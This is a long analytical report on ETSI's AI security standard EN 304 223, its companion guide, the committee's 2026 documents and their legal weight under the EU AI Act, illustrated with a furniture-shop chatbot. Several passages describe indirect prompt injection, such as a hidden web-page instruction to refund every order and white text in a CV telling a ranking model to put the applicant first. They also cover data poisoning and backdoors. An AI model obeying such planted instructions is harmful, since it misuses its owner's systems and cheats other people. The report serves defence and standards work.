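Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service chatbot on a language model that it rents from a provider through an API. When a customer asks a question, the chatbot searches the shop's help pages and the manufacturers' public assembly instructions and gives the model the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot can also look up orders and issue refunds.

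The provider is a developer because it created the model. The shop is also a developer because it adapted the model into a new system. It is the system operator too, and a data custodian because it controls the order records. The shop therefore still has most of the duties, even though it rents the model.

**External components.** Before using the model, the shop must do a security risk assessment that covers risks specific to AI. It must also do due diligence on the provider, but only "should" make sure that the provider follows the standard. The weaker verb is realistic because a small shop has little power to insist on compliance.

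If the model is not "well-documented or secured", the shop must justify its choice in writing, assess the risk and put controls in place, then share the justification with its customers in an accessible form. ETSI does not define "well-documented". On a strict reading, the shop would need a written justification for most commercial models, because many providers reveal little about their training data. A few pages of instructions for programmers would be enough on a loose reading.

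ETSI's companion *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) gives an example of this. A company chooses a chatbot API with little documentation because it handles many languages better than its competitors, and justifies the choice with performance figures. The company then tests the API with hostile inputs, limits the query rate, watches for odd behaviour and gives users a summary of the risks. In another example, a company changes providers because the old one refuses to include promises about encryption, data retention and retraining in the contract.

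The shop has to limit the chatbot's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and assess the risk of those permissions. The chatbot needs to see only the orders of the customer it is talking to. It may need to refund a damaged lamp, but not a whole year's purchases.

This is probably the most valuable provision for a chatbot because it works even when the model has been fooled. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a manufacturer's web page telling the chatbot to refund every order it can find. If the payment system accepts only one refund per conversation, up to €50, the chatbot can follow the instruction and still do little harm.

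In the guide, ETSI warns that an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce them. It suggests listing every connection the chatbot has, with its permissions, and asking a security specialist what damage the chatbot could do with them. The shop should also consider what would happen if the chatbot used its connections in the wrong sequence, for example by paying a refund before checking the order.

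The shop may also want a person to approve large refunds. ETSI only recommends human oversight, but if the shop relies on such approval to control a risk, it "shall" build, test and maintain the technical measures that make it work. ETSI suggests that an option to cancel is enough for low-impact actions such as booking an appointment, while riskier ones should wait for a person's approval. It also warns against designs that get staff used to clicking "approve" without looking.

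The shop "shall" re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use, even though the provider has presumably tested it. The shop could keep a set of 100 test conversations, each containing a hidden instruction. If the current model follows one of these instructions and its replacement follows eight, the shop has a good reason to delay the change.

ETSI weakens this requirement in the guide. As an example for chatbots, it suggests that a company consult other people's evaluations of the model *or* run its own tests. A shop that only reads a published evaluation has not re-run it, and would not learn how the model behaves with the shop's own instructions, documents and refund system.

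The shop must also tell its customers before a model changes, and in the guide ETSI recommends at least a month's notice. The shop may be unable to give this notice if the provider replaces the model without warning. ETSI only recommends that developers help operators with changes, for example by offering early access or keeping separate versions of an API available.

Developers "shall" publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. If the shop downloaded a model file to run on its own computers, it could check the file against the published hash. Because the shop uses the model through an API, it never receives a file and has no comparable way to confirm which model is answering its customers. ETSI's guide marks this provision "not applicable" to chatbots of this kind.

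Even for a downloaded model, the requirement is incomplete. ETSI presents hashes as a way to verify that a component is authentic, but does not require the signature that would stop an attacker from replacing the hash along with the file. As a partial remedy, ETSI's guide suggests that developers publish the hash in several places, such as their website and code repository, so that an attacker would have to change all of them. ETSI also does not require anyone to check the hash.

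Providers must record where their public training data came from, and are advised to note the address and time of collection. Suppose researchers reveal in June that attackers altered a popular reference website for three hours in March. A provider that noted both details can check within minutes whether it copied the altered pages. Without the time, it knows only that it used the website at some point. Examining the data itself would be much harder because the poisoned share can be far below a thousandth of one percent, as the experiment with 250 documents showed.

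The shop depends on the provider for this information, but the duty to share it is also weak. A developer "shall" document the design of its system but only "should" make the documentation available to operators.

This provision doesn't cover the assembly instructions that the shop's chatbot retrieves, because they are not training data. Yet an altered page can mislead the chatbot immediately. ETSI's guide covers this case by advising companies to log the address and time for all data they use for retrieval.

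As the operator, the shop "shall" log the actions of the system and its users to support investigations. It "should" analyse the logs for signs of an attack, but it can conform without ever looking at them. ETSI also sets no minimum period for keeping logs, which matters because somebody may discover an attack months later.

The rules on prompts overlap. The shop's chatbot, like most, has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its tone and limits. Under principle 2, developers "shall" create an audit trail that includes the management of prompts, but under principle 8 they "should" have an audit log of changes to system prompts. A cautious shop would treat the log as compulsory. When the chatbot retrieves documents, ETSI advises recording the search terms and the identity of each document found. The shop could then trace a strange refund to the web page that caused it.

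The shop must also train its staff in AI security, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and write and test plans for incidents and recovery. ETSI suggests that the recovery plan include a second model provider, or at least a set of prewritten replies for when the model fails. Most of this extends procedures a large retailer already has, but a shop with six employees would be starting from nothing. ETSI makes no exception for size. It exempts only academics who build systems purely for research.

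### Prompt injection and other gaps

Indirect prompt injection, the attack that most threatens the shop's chatbot, appears only in the introduction to ETSI's standard, not in any of its 72 provisions.

Some of the provisions cover hidden instructions in general terms. Developers and operators "shall" ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, a term ETSI defines broadly enough to include hidden instructions. They must also check and clean inputs when designing a model. But the provision on threat modelling, the systematic search for possible attacks, lists only data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A shop that had not trained a model could examine these three attacks, find that they mostly concern the provider, and conclude that it was safe.

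ETSI also recommends checking that a model's outputs do not give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". This provision does not cover most indirect injections, because the person who gains influence is the author of a document that the model reads, who is usually neither an operator nor an end-user.

The standard also neglects some of the older attacks in the group's survey of defences. It does not contain the words "evasion" or "backdoor", and it refers to model stealing only as reverse engineering.

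The requirement to withstand attacks has a different weakness. Nobody knows how to build a language model that withstands every adversarial attack, and most of the defences in the group's survey fail against an attacker who adapts. ETSI admits in a later provision that more risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. If auditors applied the requirement literally, every company would fail. If they instead accept any reasonable effort, two auditors may reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. The requirement is neither unambiguous nor testable, and ETSI's drafting rules call for both.

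Several duties depend on the company's own preferences. Operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they find, taking into account the cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". Infrastructure monitoring should follow the company's "risk appetite". Confidential training data needs "proportionate" protection, and developers have to supply security updates "where possible". Suppose two shops find that an attacker could extract customers' addresses from their chatbots. One spends €20,000 on a fix, and the other accepts the risk. Both can claim to meet the provision on controls because both considered the cost and their risk tolerance, but the second shop's customers are no safer than before.

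Some flexibility of this kind is normal in security management, because no company can remove every risk and how much it should spend depends on what is at stake. But the company decides how much risk to accept, while its customers bear part of the harm. ETSI could have set minimum requirements for risks to other people's data and left the rest to the company.

### A framework without the group's reports

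Only two of the 25 entries in ETSI's reference list are ETSI documents, the guide and TS 104 216, and both accompany the standard. The list includes none of the group's reports or the committee's later editions of them. For background on threats and defences, ETSI refers readers to security agencies, NIST, MITRE's ATLAS database and companies such as Google, Cisco and Amazon.

The committee had suitable material of its own. Its report on data supply chains covers the subject of principle 7, its report on testing covers principle 9, and its threat ontology covers principle 3. New editions of all three were available by March 2025, a month before the specification came out. Cadzow had wanted the baseline to be the top-level framework for all of ETSI's work on securing AI, but the standard does not direct readers to most of that work.

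The references were also getting old when ETSI published the standard. Apart from the two companion documents, none is dated later than 2024. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although NIST had published a new one in March 2025.

The reports may have influenced the standard despite its short reference list. Many of the same people worked in the group and the committee, and the NCSC, which helped to found the group, co-wrote the guidelines behind the standard. The group had already recommended hashes, logs and minimal access rights in 2021, but these are common security measures, so they are weak evidence of a direct link.

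ETSI lists related publications for 11 of the 13 principles, and none of these lists includes an ETSI document. The most likely explanation is that the committee took over a text that already had its references. The committee could easily have added the group's reports, since informative references create no obligations.

### Does the guide complete the standard?

The standard's general wording has a good defence. The same 72 provisions have to fit a chatbot, a road-sign reader and a fraud detector that sees only payment records and so isn't exposed to prompt injection. Attacks also change faster than a European Standard can, because each revision needs a national vote. The committee can revise the guide by itself, because it is a technical report. On this view, the standard should contain the lasting duties, and the guide should explain how to meet them.

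In the 74-page guide to the 16-page standard, ETSI describes the threat behind each provision, suggests measures and applies them to four cases: a chatbot on a rented model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own language model, and a small organisation that releases a model for anyone to download. ETSI also proposes simpler methods for small teams, such as recording a risk assessment on an internal web page instead of setting up a formal risk management system.

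ETSI defines prompt injection in the guide and returns to it often. ETSI recommends testing a chatbot with malicious PDF files, warning operators about attacks that developers cannot prevent, and having a way to switch off automatic replies. In one example, a company disables its chatbot's email function after an attacker abuses it. The shop could follow most of this advice.

Some of the advice is weaker. ETSI repeatedly recommends "input validation", meaning checks on what enters the model. A program can easily check that a field contains a date, but it is much harder to check that a paragraph contains no instruction a language model might follow. Most published protections against prompt injection failed when other researchers designed attacks to beat them (see the section on defences). ETSI also rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot but a low one for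 a chatbot that summarises internal documents. The low rating is justified only if no outsider can get text into those documents, and many internal files quote emails or reports from elsewhere.

The guide also cannot make the standard more binding, because it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ETSI states in the standard that informative references are not needed for conformance. The shop can therefore ignore everything in the guide about prompt injection and still meet the standard, if its auditor accepts another way of withstanding attacks.

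The argument from generality does not fully explain the gap either. The provision on threat modelling names three attacks, and two of them, model inversion and membership inference, are not relevant to every system. ETSI could have added prompt injection to the list without excluding any type of AI, because the list only gives examples.

The guide uses the group's work, unlike the standard. Nine of its references are committee documents that began in the group, including the new editions of the problem statement, the survey of defences, the data report, the ontology and the testing report. The guide cites the data report under the provisions on external components, the supply chain and public training data. It cites the testing report under several provisions on testing, the traceability report for watermarks, and the privacy report for attempts to reconstruct training data from a model's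 answers.

Most of these citations are just a title at the end of a provision, and they do not always suit the reader. For example, a reader who wants to test a chatbot will find nothing about language models in the testing report. ETSI recommends the survey of defences as training material for developers, but omits it from the references on withstanding adversarial attacks, where it would be most relevant. For a complete list of threats, ETSI directs readers to NIST, MITRE and OWASP (a non-profit that publishes free security advice) rather than to its own ontology.

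British sources are far more prominent. Of the guide's 151 references, 47 are to publications by the NCSC or the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. A Polish or Spanish company can still use most of the security advice, but it will need other sources on data protection law.

Companies should also take the wording of the requirements from the standard itself. ETSI wrote the guide for the April 2025 specification and quotes each provision in it, but not always exactly. In the guide, for example, developers who offer an API must apply "appropriate" controls against attacks, but the standard does not include the word "appropriate" in this requirement. The guide also does not help a company prove that it has met a provision, a subject ETSI left to TS 104 216.

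## The committee's documents of 2026

In July 2026 ETSI's page for the committee showed four documents from that year. One sets requirements for computers that host AI, two deal with reporting AI incidents, and the fourth covers harm from generative AI. The page did not show TS 104 216, the specification for checking systems against the baseline standard, EN 304 223. According to Wired-Gov, TS 104 216 was still in development in January. A company could therefore say that it met EN 304 223, but it had no ETSI test to support the claim.

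### How a provision could become a test

ETSI has written such tests before, for EN 303 645, its security standard for connected consumer products such as cameras and door locks. Under the matching test specification, TS 103 701, the manufacturer states which provisions the product meets and describes how. A tester checks on paper whether the description satisfies each provision, then checks whether the product matches the description. Each test ends in a verdict. The committee could use the same method for AI.

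Take the provision that system operators "shall" log system and user actions to support security compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. For the furniture shop's chatbot, a test might go like this:

1. The shop declares that it meets the provision. It lists what it logs: customers' messages, retrieved documents, order lookups and refunds, each with a time.
2. The tester checks whether these records would be enough to investigate an incident. If the shop doesn't log refunds, it fails here.
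3. The tester holds 20 conversations with the chatbot, five of which end in a refund, and writes down what happened.
4. The tester compares these notes with the log. If a refund is missing, the shop fails. If everything is there, it passes.

The standard sets no minimum period for keeping logs, so a shop that deletes its logs every night would pass all four steps.

The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks is much harder to test. A tester would need a list of attacks, a number of attempts for each and a maximum success rate, and the standard contains none of these. If ETSI supplies them in the missing supporting document, TS 104 216, it will in effect decide how strict the requirement is.

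### Security for the computers that run AI

The longest of the four documents is ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026). A computing platform here means the servers, chips and basic software that run other people's AI, in a data centre or in smaller installations close to users ("edge computing").

The specification grew out of the group's report GR SAI 009 of 2023, which described a security framework for such platforms. In December 2023 the committee also converted the group's draft specification to its own format. The specification adopts the report's analysis of threats unchanged and relies on the report for much of its technical detail. An annex lists nine security mechanisms but describes only two and refers readers to the report for the other seven, so an engineer who wants to act on the requirements will need both documents.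 Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* quotes Cadzow as calling the specification a significant step towards "concrete and actionable" requirements.

The specification names seven security services. A platform has to offer five of them, and the other two are recommendations.

| Service | Required? | Main requirements | Main recommendations |
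|---|---|---|---|
| Protection in storage and transit | Yes | Keep models and data confidential; no customer can reach another's content | Customers manage their own keys; check files for tampering before use |
| Protection during processing | Yes | Separate, secure environments | Protect the link between the processor and the AI chip; resist overload attacks |
| Isolation of shared AI chips | Yes | Each customer has sole use of its share and cannot exceed it | Isolate in hardware; keep prompts and data apart |
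| Recovery of training | Yes, where the platform trains models | Detect faults in chips, servers and networks; resume training | None |
| Protection of logs | Yes | Store customers' AI logs; restrict access, even for administrators | Detect changes to logs; keep backups |
| Detection of inference attacks | No | None | Look for hostile queries and for answers that reveal sensitive data |
| Model bill of materials | No | If offered, provide proof that records are authentic and unchanged | Protect the keys in hardware |

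In March 2026, two months before publication, the committee changed "shall" to "should" throughout the annex that describes the platform's components. The designer of a platform has to provide the five services but can therefore choose how to build them.

### Sharing a chip

Suppose a clinic and the furniture shop rent parts of the same server. Both run their models on its accelerator, a chip designed for the large calculations in a neural network. ETSI requires the platform to reserve a share of the chip for each customer. The clinic cannot use or read the shop's share, and the shop cannot slow the clinic down by running a large job that takes more than the shop's quota.

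When customers share a chip, ETSI recommends separating them in hardware, with separate circuits and memory for each. It does not forbid letting customers take turns on the same circuits, which uses the chip more fully but can leave one customer's data behind for the next.

Most of the isolation requirements appear under the headings "EXAMPLE 1" and "EXAMPLE 2", apparently because of a formatting error. Examples in a standard normally illustrate requirements rather than set them, so a platform owner could dispute whether these sentences are binding.

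### Hiding data from the platform's own staff

Encryption protects a model on a disk or in a network cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it. At that point an administrator of the server might be able to read it. ETSI's answer is confidential computing, in which protected areas of the main processor and the accelerator do the work. When the clinic asks for such an environment, the platform sets it up in these steps:

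1. A management program checks that the clinic has permission and that enough capacity is free.
2. The protected area of the main processor measures its own hardware and software, typically by hashing them, and opens an environment there.
3. It asks the accelerator to do the same and to send back its measurements.
4. It verifies those measurements. If somebody has altered the accelerator's software, they should not match.
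5. If the clinic's security policy requires encryption between the two chips, they agree on a secret key.

The clinic's program then runs on the main processor and sends its data to the accelerator through the protected connection. According to ETSI, only the owner can access this environment, and even the operating system's administrators are locked out.

A related service ties a model to particular chips. A carmaker could encrypt its sign reader so that only the accelerators in its own roadside cameras can decrypt it. Each chip has a unique key from the factory, so a thief who copies the file to another computer cannot use it. The thief can still steal the model by querying it. These protections also don't remove a backdoor, because the platform protects whatever model the customer loads.

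### Watching for attacks and recovering from them

ETSI recommends that the platform check queries and answers for signs of an attack. The checks should work without access to the internals of the customer's model, since a platform hosts many kinds of model. They should cover adversarial examples, model stealing and "energy and latency attacks", which use inputs designed to make a model consume as much power or time as possible. ETSI suggests running separate detection models alongside the customer's model and switching between them as threats change.

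It sets no target for accuracy, although accuracy determines whether the service's results are usable. Suppose a platform handles a million queries a day, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Detection can also conflict with confidential computing, because the detector has to read the clinic's queries, which the protected environment is supposed to hide from the platform. The clinic could run the detector inside that environment, but ETSI lists no connection between the two components.

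Recovery matters because training a large model can occupy many machines for weeks. The platform has to monitor its chips, servers and network, save the state of the training, and resume once it has dealt with a fault. ETSI requires it to restore the training to the moment when the abnormality occurred. This is right for a broken chip, but if an attacker altered the data on Monday and the platform detected the change on Wednesday, a copy from Tuesday already contains the damage. The company needs a copy from before the attack, and ETSI does not say how long the platform should keep old copies.

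### A list of a model's ingredients

A model bill of materials records what went into a model: the training and test data, any pre-trained model it started from, its structure, and properties such as its accuracy. Software developers already keep similar lists of the components in their programs. If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular pre-trained model, a carmaker that keeps these records can quickly find out which of its products inherited it.

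Under ETSI's scheme, the training program sends this information to the platform. The platform hashes or signs it with a key it protects, and returns a "proof manifest". An investigator can later use the manifest to check that nobody has changed the record. Like the signed hashes in the data supply chain, the manifest proves only that the record is the one the developer submitted, so it would still be valid if the developer had left out an embarrassing data set.

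ETSI warns that the list can also help attackers, who could see which components a model depends on and use that to plan attacks. It advises dividing the entries into public and private, and choosing them for usefulness rather than completeness. It does not specify a format for the manifest, but acknowledges that one needs to be standardised before manifests can be widely adopted.

### How the platform specification fits the baseline

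Under TS 104 033, a platform "shall" support the committee's specification on explicability but only "should" support the baseline, EN 304 223, so it can comply without supporting the baseline. An annex maps TS 104 033 to EN 304 223 provision by provision. It gives the platform the role of system operator, which is odd because EN 304 223 assigns that role to an organisation, with duties that a platform cannot perform.

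ETSI also applies its standard for connected consumer products to these platforms, but does so confusingly. One table marks the ban on universal default passwords "n/a", while another marks the group of provisions containing that ban as mandatory wherever a platform uses passwords. Following the second table is safer for data centre operators.

### A common record for AI incidents

In August 2025 the committee told the International Telecommunication Union that it was starting work on an "AI Common Incident Expression" (ITU, *LS/i on new work item in ETSI TC SAI*, 2025). It published two parts of this work in March 2026. Several organisations already collected reports of AI incidents, but each used its own structure, with no common way to find or combine their records.

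The second part, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026), or TS 104 158-2, sets out the record, which has 30 fields. One gives the version of the format, and the other 29 come from OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which aims to let countries report in the same way while keeping their own laws. Eight fields are compulsory. The rest cover such things as the people affected, the industry, the system's degree of autonomy and the steps for reproducing the incident.

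The attack on LiteLLM that Sophos reported in 2026 shows how the record works. A security company might fill it in like this, with the compulsory fields first:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.1 |
| Title | Attack on LiteLLM |
| Description | Attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours and targeted databases that held keys to paid AI services |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Free text: flaw in software that connects applications to language models |
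| Submitter | Name and contact details; "knowledgeable of the incident" |
| Supporting material | Web address of Sophos's report |
| Severity | "hazard", or "incident" if the attack caused actual harm |
| Type of harm | "economic/property" |
| AI product (optional) | LiteLLM |
| Affected parties (optional) | "business" |
| Business function (optional) | "ICT management and information security" |
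| Date and country (optional) | Blank |

The record would be useful for counting incidents and comparing industries, but it would do little to help a company that runs LiteLLM tell whether it is at risk, because it has no dedicated fields for the flaw's catalogue number, the affected versions or the fix. ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), the first part of the series, states that AI safety and AI security need different information. ETSI plans a third part, a "security container", which was not on the committee's page in July.

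Other gaps affect every kind of incident. A record can be complete without a date. It also has no field for when the company learned of the incident, although the AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which ETSI quotes, run from that day. ETSI defines a unique identifier for each incident, but the record has no field for it, so a database may count the LiteLLM attack twice if Sophos and a government agency both report it.

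### From the record to an exchange

Under the first part, TS 104 158-1, anyone can publish a directory of resources on AI incidents, as ETSI did not want a central database. Each entry has seven fields, of which five are compulsory: the format version, the resource's type, name and address, and a contact. A resource can be a collection of incident records, a technical specification, additional information such as a model's bill of materials, or another directory.

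This last type lets the system spread, because one directory can include another. The security company puts its LiteLLM record in a collection on its own server and lists the collection in its directory. A national agency adds that directory to its own, and anyone who follows the agency's directory can then find the record. ETSI took the design from GCVE, a decentralised scheme, supported by Luxembourg's computer incident centre, for cataloguing software flaws.

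The arrangement has no single operator who can fail or refuse an entry, but nobody checks the entries either. ETSI lists five parts of any exchange of security information: structuring it, finding it, agreeing on trust, requesting and sending it, and protecting its integrity. The two documents deal mainly with the first two. A competitor could publish a false record about a company's chatbot, and the format includes no signature for readers to check.

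The specifications also look unfinished. Each includes a template in JSON, a text format that programs can read, but software cannot load either template because of missing commas and other errors. Several addresses still read "tbd". ETSI also miscopied the OECD's lists. The OECD's severity scale ends with "disaster", while ETSI's lists "incident" twice and omits "disaster", although ETSI defines the term. ETSI's list of tasks omits "content generation", which reports about generative AI are likely to need. Even with the commas restored, the template would reject the free-text entry in the LiteLLM record because it accepts only the listed answers.

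According to NIST, ISO and IEC are turning the same OECD framework into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, with a minimal set of data for describing an incident. If its format differs from ETSI's in details such as the severity scale, someone will have to translate between the two, which is the problem ETSI set out to solve.

### Harm from generative AI

The committee's fourth document, *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (TR 104 159, 2026), concerns people harmed by AI, whether or not they use it. It covers seven harms: prompt injection, misinformation, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), loss of confidentiality, malicious code, spam and deepfakes. It also discusses copyright and reviews laws and voluntary codes in ten jurisdictions, including Brazil's AI bill and China's rules on labelling generated content.

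ETSI had already devoted a report, GR SAI 011 (later TR 104 062), to deepfakes. The new report covers them in about two of its 36 pages, with an emphasis on what happens after one is made.

ETSI divides the countermeasures between the services that generate content and the places where it spreads. A generating service can build in safeguards from the start, attach metadata to its output (such as a note in the file that AI made the picture), and hire people to try to misuse the service before others do. For content already in circulation, ETSI lists detection, enforcement, reporting and removal.

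Suppose a fraudster makes a video in which the furniture shop's owner announces a fake sale. A well-designed generator might refuse to make it or label the file, but the label disappears if the fraudster films the screen. The shop then depends on the social network to detect the video, or to act quickly when the owner reports it. The second group of measures therefore matters more for victims, who cannot influence which generator a fraudster uses.

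The report is more modest than its publicity. ETSI published it as a technical report, which cannot prescribe anything, and arranged it by harm and countermeasure rather than by the 13 principles of EN 304 223. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* had announced that the report would apply those principles to generative AI, and IoT Insider had promised "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. The report does give prompt injection more prominence than the standard does, with separate clauses on direct and indirect attacks.

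### Data quality and AI agents

In September 2026, *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reported on another ETSI document, TR 104 180. The document appears to come from ETSI's committee on data, whose chair presented it, rather than from the committee on securing AI. It contains formulas for 18 measures of data quality, grouped into basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy. In a test on American census data, 31% of men but 11% of women counted as high earners, which the researchers treated as a warning of bias. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals.

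These measures could help a company that buys labelled data, for example by exposing thousands of duplicate records. They do not protect against a careful attacker, because a collection with 250 poisoned documents among millions could still score very highly on completeness and accuracy.

None of the committee's four documents of 2026 is specifically about AI agents. The incident record has fields for a system's autonomy and for incidents that involve several AI systems, and the platform specification recommends keeping prompts separate from data to prevent injection attacks. But most of the platform's protections separate one customer from another. For example, an agent that misuses its permission to pay refunds stays within its share of the chip, so these protections would not stop it.

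## What legal weight the committee's standards carry by late 2026

ETSI's main argument for replacing the group in 2023 was that only a committee could work on Commission requests. It named the AI Act first among the laws that might lead to such a request. By late 2026 the Commission had issued two requests to support the Act, and neither went to ETSI.

### Who received the request under the AI Act

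In December 2022 the European Commission circulated a draft request, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2022), addressed to CEN and CENELEC but not ETSI. It adopted the request on 22 May 2023 with the same two addressees. ETSI announced its new committee almost five months later.

On 23 June 2025 the Commission repealed its first standardisation request and issued a new one, because the AI Act had changed during the negotiations and CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) was still addressed only to CEN and CENELEC, as a continuation of the work they had started, although ETSI had published its baseline specification two months earlier.

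The request covers ten subjects. On cybersecurity, the eighth, it calls for standards on every element of Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. CEN and CENELEC must take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate", particularly on cybersecurity and testing. They must also try to cooperate with ETSI and report to the Commission on how they used its work.

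This gives ETSI some influence, but CEN and CENELEC decide what is appropriate. The clause applies to any work ETSI has produced, whatever the type of document, so the old group's reports would have qualified without a committee.

The Commission did not explain in the 2025 request why it left ETSI out. ETSI's voting rules at the time are one likely reason for the original choice of addressees. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that ETSI's procedures gave some corporate interests too much voting power. ETSI introduced its separate procedure for requested documents on 30 June 2023, five weeks after the Commission adopted the first AI request.

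The two committees also had different stated purposes, according to the scopes reproduced in Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024). JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, was meant primarily to "underpin" EU legislation, policies, principles and values. The scope of ETSI's committee described threats to and from AI and did not mention EU law.

### The draft standard for Article 15

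JTC 21 responded to the cybersecurity request with prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), where "pr" means draft. It is mainly for high-risk systems, though other developers can use it too. The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), evasion, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of them. Article 15 uses the same five verbs, and ETSI's committee also added them to its survey of defences in 2024.

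Suppose a company sells a program that uses a language model to rank job applications. The AI Act treats AI used in recruitment as high-risk. An applicant could write an instruction in white type at the bottom of a CV, telling the model to put him first. Following the order of the draft's clauses, the company might deal with this as follows:

1. It describes how employers use the program and lists what needs protection, such as the model and its ranking instructions.
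2. It looks for weaknesses. The model reads text from strangers and cannot reliably distinguish that text from instructions.
3. It identifies the threat, an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV.
4. It judges the risk. The applicant could take an interview from a better candidate, so the company decides to act.
5. It chooses measures, such as removing invisible text and having a recruiter read every shortlisted application.
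6. It tests the program with hidden instructions of its own, records how much knowledge it assumed the attacker had, and compares the results with its acceptance criteria.
7. It documents all of this.

The draft covers some attacks better than EN 304 223 does. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a clause on threats to generative models. Its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while in use, which would cover the altered assembly instructions in the furniture shop example. But JTC 21 left conventional cybersecurity out of the draft, so the company needs other standards for things like passwords and servers.

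The draft lets a company use an alternative if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided the company justifies the alternative in the technical documentation. An inspector will therefore still have to judge whether the company's reasons are good enough. JTC 21 also states that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack.

The draft has no normative references, so applying it doesn't require EN 304 223 or any other ETSI document. A company that already follows EN 304 223 could reuse its threat analysis and records but would have to rearrange them. The terms also differ. ETSI's "system operator" is the organisation that deploys a system and keeps it running, while "operator" in the AI Act and the draft also includes the provider, importer and distributor.

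JTC 21 missed the Commission's deadline of 31 August 2025 for delivering all the standards. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The national enquiry on prEN 18282 opened only on 7 May 2026. German comments were due by 15 July, according to the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In June, iTeh's catalogue entry for the draft gave a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, more than 16 months after the deadline and less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires.

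### Has the Official Journal cited EN 304 223?

The first standard to be cited under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came from CEN and CENELEC rather than ETSI. They announced its publication on 30 July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which lists cybersecurity among the subjects that other standards will cover. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider that follows EN 18286 now gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). This presumption does not extend to the cybersecurity duty in Article 15.

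EN 304 223 could not have been cited in the same way, because ETSI's members proposed it themselves and a harmonised standard must be made in response to a Commission request. The Estonian catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists "None" under "Directives or regulations". One commercial catalogue prints "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)" next to ETSI documents, but it prints the same line next to technical reports, which contain no requirements, so the line is not evidence of a citation.

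The Commission could not solve this simply by adding EN 304 223 to its list. Its request requires each harmonised standard to have an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. It also calls for test methods and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. EN 304 223 has no such annex and still lacked its test specification in July 2026.

The recruitment company can still use EN 304 223 to organise its security work and show the results to an inspector, but it has to prove for itself that the work satisfies Article 15. Its competitors have to do the same until the Official Journal cites a cybersecurity standard.

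On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop harmonised standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Cost is also an obstacle for small companies. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft of prEN 18282, while EN 304 223 is free to download.

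### The postponed duties

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties that these standards are meant to support. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the old ones.

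| High-risk AI systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as toys, machinery and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Mondaq, the delay happened partly because standards were late and partly because some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the rules.

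The delay should leave time to cite prEN 18282. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 nearly three months after CEN and CENELEC announced its publication. At the same pace, prEN 18282, which covers cybersecurity, would be cited in April 2027 if it were published on 12 January, about eight months before the first duties apply. But EN 18286 deals with a company's procedures, and the Commission may take longer to assess a standard on technical attacks, or may cite only part of it.

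Most users of AI will not have these duties. The furniture shop's chatbot is not in a high-risk category, so Article 15 does not apply to it. The shop does have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that this rule has applied since 2 August 2026. To secure the chatbot, the shop can follow EN 304 223, another standard or none.

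### The second route: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software as well as hardware, takes full effect in December 2027. Its Article 12 deals with products that are also high-risk AI systems. Such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
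- The manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that Act requires.
- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

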